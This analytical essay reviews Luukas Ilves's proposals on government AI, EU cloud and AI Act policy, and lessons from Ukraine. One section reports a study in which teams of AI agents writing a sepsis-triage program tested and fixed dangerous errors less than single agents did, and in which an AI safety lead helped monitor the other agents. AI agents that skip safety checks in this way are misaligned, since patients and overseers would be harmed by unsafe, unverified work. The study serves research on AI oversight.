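His main remedy is openness. He wants governments to publish data, algorithms, software, uses and the outcomes of automated decisions, and to let people question decisions about themselves. Publishing outcomes is probably the most useful of these measures. If an agency published refusal rates for different groups, researchers could spot a suspicious pattern without understanding the model. The code of a large language model reveals little about why someone's claim was refused, and agencies can't publish the health or benefit records behind most of their decisions.

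Ilves also wants governments to consider what they lose by not having AI. He argues that even imperfect systems can often be more consistent, predictable and fair than human decision-makers, and adds that "you can't bribe a computer". Someone could still bribe the person who configures it, though. He is right to compare AI with human decisions, since officials also make mistakes and have prejudices, but the essay gives no figures for how often AI does better. The permit case also shows a weakness of consistency, because a single omission can affect every similar application. But once someone finds the fault, an agency can correct it everywhere at once, which is hard to do with the habits of a hundred officials.

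Ilves writes that "AI to monitor AI" is becoming essential as models become more complex. He also thinks governments must first decide what they want, because "until we define those aims, AI can't align with them". The risks discussed in the essay and the podcast are mostly bad data, poorly chosen goals, weak security and misinformation. Neither discusses AI that deliberately evades control, or AI as a possible cause of catastrophe.

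### Teams of agents

Clear aims may not be enough when several agents share a job, as they would in much of what Ilves proposes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The agents could not meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient.

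In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With two older models, the difference was 1 to 5 points. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, 3 points. A government therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different job.

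The researchers attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the work. They were less likely to test the finished program, so they found fewer of its dangerous mistakes, and they were less likely to fix those they found. These differences accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The explanation was weaker for the news task. Agents in teams behaved the same way there, but this consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model.

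Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Appointing one agent as safety lead, responsible for the end result and with the power to change any part of it, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification. Since the lead was also an AI, the results suggest that AI can monitor AI, provided one agent has clear responsibility and enough power to act.

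Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's Claude models, and every team used a single model. A government's agents would probably come from several suppliers, which might make coordination better or worse. The tasks also forced a conflict between safety and cost that many public services face, though usually in a less extreme form.

In Estonia the harder problem may be giving anyone the powers of a safety lead. With the storm-damaged house, agents at the insurer, the relief fund and the building inspectorate could each finish their step correctly, and the family could still move back into an unsafe home. The lead in the experiment could change any file in a shared workspace, but Estonian agencies keep their own registers and make their own decisions. A lead for such a case would more likely need the power to halt it and pass it to a named official. The agencies would have to agree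 on that official before any agent started work.

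## What does he want Europe to do about AI, and what does he draw from Ukraine?

Ilves wants Europe to use AI sooner and more widely, with American technology where that is the best available. He made this case in *What if the EU Was Really Serious About AI?*, an article published on 30 April 2025 by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), which promotes transatlantic cooperation on technology policy. Ilves has also advised Ukraine's government. He thinks the Ukrainian state kept working after the 2022 invasion because it could move quickly, and that this mattered more to its resilience than certificates and spare systems.

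The article was a reply to the AI Continent Action Plan, the European Commission's programme for catching up with the United States and China. Ilves thought the plan fell far short. He called the pace of the new Trump administration remarkable, whatever one thought of its politics. He also saw things to learn from China, such as its support for open-source AI, though he expected many democracies to find its way of governing AI unpalatable.

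### Cloud capacity instead of gigafactories

The Commission's main answer to the shortage of computing power is the "AI gigafactory", a very large data centre for advanced AI, built with public support. Ilves would spend the money on commercial cloud capacity instead. Governments would sign long-term contracts with cloud companies or subsidise their customers, and Europe would triple its data-centre capacity by 2028 rather than 2030–2032.

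He explains the mechanism only briefly, but it is similar to how power plants are financed. If a group of ministries and hospitals commits to buying a fixed amount of computing for ten years, a company can borrow against that contract and start building. The company bears the risk of construction cost overruns, while the public buyers risk paying for capacity they don't need.

Much of this money would probably go to American companies. The three largest US providers hold nearly two-thirds of Europe's cloud market, while European providers' share fell from 27% in 2017 to 15%, according to *Europe Tried to Take Control of Its Digital Stack in 2025* (Stokel-Walker, 2025). The 2028 target also looks unrealistic in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, where data centres now cluster. The average wait for a grid connection in these cities is seven to ten years, and a contract with a cloud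 company would not shorten it.

The EU kept its plan for AI gigafactories and expanded it from the five Ilves had written about to seven in the call for bids that opened on 30 July 2026. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports over €10 billion in public money, including contributions from member states, and a hoped-for €20 billion more in private investment. Each site should have at least 100,000 advanced chips, which would make it about four times as powerful as the EU's current AI data centres, according to *EU lays out USD 11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

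Much of this is still only planned. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, reported that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American. Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was still describing the seven sites as a plan in November 2026. The heavy reliance on private investors brings the scheme somewhat closer to what Ilves wanted. Because the chips would be American, a gigafactory would reduce Europe's dependence on the United States but not end it.

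### An offer to American companies

Ilves's most contested proposal is to "Europeanize" the US hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. They would get full access to the European market if they kept data in Europe, did research and development there and complied with EU security rules. He thinks this would turn Europe's dependence on these companies into domestic capacity without cutting Europe off from the best tools.

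He adds that their access should be "insulated from potential trade retaliation". This apparently means that the EU would spare compliant companies if it retaliated against American tariffs. A company is more likely to build a research centre if it knows that a trade dispute won't shut it out of the market. But the EU would be giving up one of its stronger bargaining tools without requiring Washington to give up any.

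### Data, researchers and partners

On data, he wants to rewrite parts of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, so that organisations could use clearly anonymised datasets of high public value without fear of breaking the law. The changes would also let them rely more easily on "legitimate interest", a legal ground for processing personal data without asking for consent. He would pay organisations to share good data and publish a map of every significant European dataset, listing the legal status and a contact for each.

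Csernatoni (2025) argues in *The EU’s AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, that critics overstate how much the GDPR holds AI back. She thinks strict data protection makes people more willing to share good data and pushes companies towards methods that need less data. For a hospital, the GDPR's effect may depend on the dataset. A hospital can anonymise a million X-rays fairly safely by removing the names, but the full history of a patient with a rare disease may identify that person even without a name.

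Ilves would also fund 1,000 professorships in AI for ten years to bring senior researchers back from the United States. He would move 5–10% of a €140 billion EU social programme, or €7–14 billion, to retraining people for AI. He wants targets for public services that anyone can check, such as AI reading 90% of cancer screenings by 2030. He criticises the Action Plan for not mentioning defence, since AI has been crucial to Ukraine's military success.

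His preference for open-source AI fits Europe's position as an underdog. A ministry that rents a closed model depends on the company that owns it, but it could move an open model to another cloud if prices rose or relations worsened. He also wants Europe to build and invest with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Ukraine and others instead of creating a "Fortress Europe".

The Commission's position on these last two points is now fairly close to his. In June 2026 it published *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, has named Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea among Europe's trusted partners, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Henna Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President European Commission*.

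### Do his adoption figures measure the same thing?

Ilves writes that only 13% of European companies say AI is core to their business, against 49% in the United States and 83% in China. He gives no source. All three numbers match published surveys, but those surveys used different questions and different groups of respondents.

The European figure is almost certainly Eurostat's for 2024. *AI on the rise among European businesses* (Dell'Anna and Yilmaz, 2025) reported that just over 13% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI. Any use counted, so the figure included small firms that ran text-analysis software, even if AI was marginal to their business.

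The American figure probably comes from PwC's *Tech leaders prep for the future of AI*, in which 49% of chief information officers said their company had fully integrated AI into its core business strategy. Only 78 took part, so 49% is about 38 people. The survey covered Fortune 1000 and private companies. The Chinese figure matches SAS's *Global Market Research*, in which 83% of Chinese decision-makers said their organisations used generative AI. That survey covered only organisations with at least 500 staff.

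SAS's results are easier to compare because it asked the same questions everywhere. In North America 20% of organisations had fully implemented generative AI, compared with 7% in each of the two European regions, so Ilves is right that Europe was behind, by a factor of almost three. But on this measure the United States (24%) was ahead of China (19%), contrary to his ranking. Eurostat's figure has since risen to 20% for 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

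The Commission now describes Europe's problem in almost the opposite way. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*, which presented the June 2026 package, blamed decades of "adopting faster than developing". That phrase referred to digital technology in general, so Europe could well have bought a lot of foreign software and still be slow to use AI. But the two diagnoses lead to different policies. A government worried about slow adoption will buy the best tools from anyone, while one worried about weak development will accept somewhat worse tools if European companies make them.

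### The AI Act

The AI Act sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is. Ilves wants to amend it in three ways:

- Regulators would audit high-risk systems within 30 days, using templates approved in advance, while low-risk systems would pass with minimal obligations.
- Mature, low-risk uses, such as planning bus routes or inspecting factory products by camera, would be exempt outright.
- One national authority would make one decision, valid across the EU. At present, he writes, any EU regulator can investigate any provider.

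Suppose an Estonian company sells software that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk. Under his scheme the Estonian authority would have a month to check it, and the company could then sell it in France without a second investigation. That would help small companies most, because they can't afford lawyers in several countries. But if the software marked down French vocational qualifications, an Estonian auditor might easily miss it, and the French authority could no longer step in. Companies would also have a reason to apply wherever the checks were most lenient.

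The exemptions might change less than he suggests. Csernatoni points out that the Act already leaves most systems free of heavy obligations. A published list would still save a company the cost of finding out whether those obligations apply to it.

Ilves had earlier welcomed the Act as an effort to harmonise standards, provided that it did not critically thwart innovation, according to the host's paraphrase in the e-Governance Academy podcast. The interview probably dates from late 2024, because he had already left office and spoke of the past five years of Ukraine's digital ministry, which was founded in 2019. The two positions are compatible, because a single decision valid everywhere would be a form of harmonisation, and by April 2025 he evidently thought the Act was failing his condition.

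In November 2025 the Commission proposed its own amendments, including a delay to the duties for high-risk systems. The delay would give companies more time, but it wouldn't shorten an audit or make one country's decision valid in another. Seven months later the EU still wanted to move faster on AI without weakening its core rules, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).

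### EuroStack's case against relying on American clouds

EuroStack is an industry-led foundation that wants Europe to build, buy and fund more of its own technology. Economist Cristina Caffarra, who chairs it, and board member Stéfane Fermigier give their reasons in HiPEAC's *By not controlling our critical digital infrastructure, we have ceded control*.

Their first concern is that two American laws, the CLOUD Act and FISA, can force a provider to disclose data to the US government regardless of European privacy rules. If an American company runs a data centre in Frankfurt, for example, the US government can order it to hand over designs that a German manufacturer stores there.

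They also worry about political pressure and money. European leaders fear that a US president could order companies to cut off services, and Stokel-Walker reports that 99% of the Commission's own cloud systems depend on American firms. Fermigier cites an estimate that Europe's spending on US cloud and software is worth €264 billion a year to the American economy. The foundation would reserve 20–30% of the roughly €80 billion that European public buyers spend with US suppliers each year, or €16–24 billion. Fermigier runs a software company, so he could gain from such a rule. Caffarra says the aim is to raise Europe's share of its own market from 10–20% in several segments to 30–40%, without shutting Americans out.

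EuroStack has five tests for a sovereign provider, and Ilves's conditions cover only some of them.

| EuroStack's test | Ilves's terms for US hyperscalers |
|---|---|
| The parent company is European and free of outside control | No such condition |
| Services run mostly on open-source software, so customers can leave | No such condition, though he favours open source elsewhere |
| European residents run the service from within Europe | Only what EU security rules demand |
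| All data stays in the EU, including backups | Data stays in Europe |
| Most research on the core technology takes place in Europe | Some research takes place in Europe |

The missing condition about the parent company matters most because it determines whose orders the provider must obey. Clingendael's *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026) concludes that the "sovereign clouds" American companies now offer don't resolve European worries about confidentiality and continuity of service. Encryption could protect stored files if the customer alone held the keys, but it would not keep the service running if the US government ordered the company to stop.

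Ilves's terms partly answer the economic complaint, since research centres bring jobs and skills. His practical argument, that Europe has no replacement ready, is also strong. Zach Meyers of the Center on Regulation in Europe told Stokel-Walker that building a European rival to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud is "pie in the sky" and that wholesale decoupling could do more harm than good. Estimates of the cost of independence range from €300 billion over a decade to €5 trillion, so the true figure is very uncertain.

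A government could follow Ilves for most of its computing and EuroStack for the systems it can't do without. A city's bus-route planner can run on an American cloud because a week without it would be a nuisance, but losing the population register would be more serious. The Commission seems to be moving towards this division, since Virkkunen has promised a sovereign cloud with data kept in Europe for sensitive services.

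### Carnegie Europe's case against deregulation

Csernatoni mainly objects that looser rules would weaken democratic control of AI without fixing the lack of capital, fragmented market and dependence on foreign infrastructure that she blames for holding Europe back. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion of venture capital for AI, compared with $68 billion in the United States. She also argues that Silicon Valley owes its success largely to decades of public money and much less to light regulation.

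Her best example of what people lose through deregulation is the AI liability directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025. When an AI system harms someone, the victim usually can't see inside it and so struggles to prove what went wrong. The directive would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases, leaving the company to disprove it. Ilves mentions the withdrawal only as a sign that the Commission might be willing to simplify. He asks for more simplification, and his conditions for hyperscalers would not help such a victim.

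Still, Ilves and Csernatoni both want much more investment, and she accepts that a reputation for heavy regulation scares off founders and investors. In *Impact of AI Adoption and Innovation on EU Global Competitiveness*, notes for a presentation, she recommends applying the AI Act "pragmatically", with early guidance and supervised trials. That would address some of Ilves's complaints about delay without changing the law itself.

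### What Ukraine taught him

Ilves told Pearce that Ukraine's resilience at the start of the war came from being able to act when something unforeseen happened, rather than from the standard security measures of redundancy, certification and assurance. The government moved almost all of its work into the cloud within weeks and launched new services just as quickly. Valeriya Ionan, a former Ukrainian deputy minister for digital transformation, makes a similar argument in *The agentic state: why Europe must act now*, which draws on a podcast conversation with Ilves. She writes that critical systems moved within days.

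Both have worked for the government they praise, but the move was impressively fast on either account. It is weaker evidence against redundancy, since a copy of a register in a foreign data centre is itself a spare system. The copy was useful because a missile aimed at Kyiv could not destroy it. Ukraine was able to make it late and very fast because it still held its capital and had working data centres to copy from.

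An attack on Estonia during Ilves's term as CIO is better evidence that preparation works. In August 2022, after the government removed a Soviet tank monument from Narva, attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic. Ilves called it the most extensive attack since 2007 and said it had gone largely unnoticed in Estonia. Sites stay up through such a flood mainly because their operators have installed filters and spare capacity beforehand.

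He also saw Ukrainian speed firsthand. Ukraine had earlier copied Estonia's identity laws and service designs, but when Estonia built its own state app, Estonian developers worked with the team behind Ukraine's app. Ilves says they learned a lot from the Ukrainians, though he talks more about pace than features. He said, figuratively, that the Estonians would still be editing the meeting notes when the Ukrainians came back with their part finished. He said Estonians used to joke that Western Europeans were slow, and now felt like Western Europeans themselves.

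### Does the cloud move support using foreign providers?

Ukraine's experience supports his conclusions up to a point. Amazon and Microsoft were among the companies that helped Ukraine, and they could immediately offer secure capacity abroad, which a half-built European alternative could not have done. But the United States firmly supported Ukraine in 2022. Csernatoni cites a March 2025 report that it was willing to use its control over Starlink, the satellite internet service, to put pressure on Kyiv. Ukraine depended on American technology in both cases, but American policy had changed.

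Estonia already keeps a copy of its official records in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg. Cerulus and O'Regan (2026) reported in *L'Estonia ha un piano digitale per difendersi dalla Russia* that it now wants to be able to run its essential services from abroad if Russia destroys its data centres or occupies the country. To prepare for this, developers are building secure applications on two American clouds, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services, and on the state's own cloud. Ilves ranks this kind of redundancy below speed, but a country of 1.3 million people on Russia's border can't count on having several weeks to move.

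On 6 November 2026, Estonia also joined a Nordic-Baltic commitment to reduce reliance on a handful of technology companies, according to *Estonia Confronts Its Tech Dependence* (Teige, 2026). Six days later, a Microsoft outage hit companies and governments around the world. V2 Security advertised the talk it hosted by Ilves in May 2026 as a call for European "digital resilience and strategic autonomy". Those are the organiser's words, so they don't show that he has moved closer to EuroStack.

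Ilves may now have some say in how Estonia handles this. He was due to take charge of public-sector AI on the Eesti.ai board in October 2026, according to Деловые ведомости's *Лукас Ильвес возглавит внедрение ИИ в государственном секторе Эстонии* (2026). Using both Azure and Amazon protects the state if one of them breaks down, but not if an order from Washington covers both, so Estonia would also need to be able to run its most important services on its own platform.
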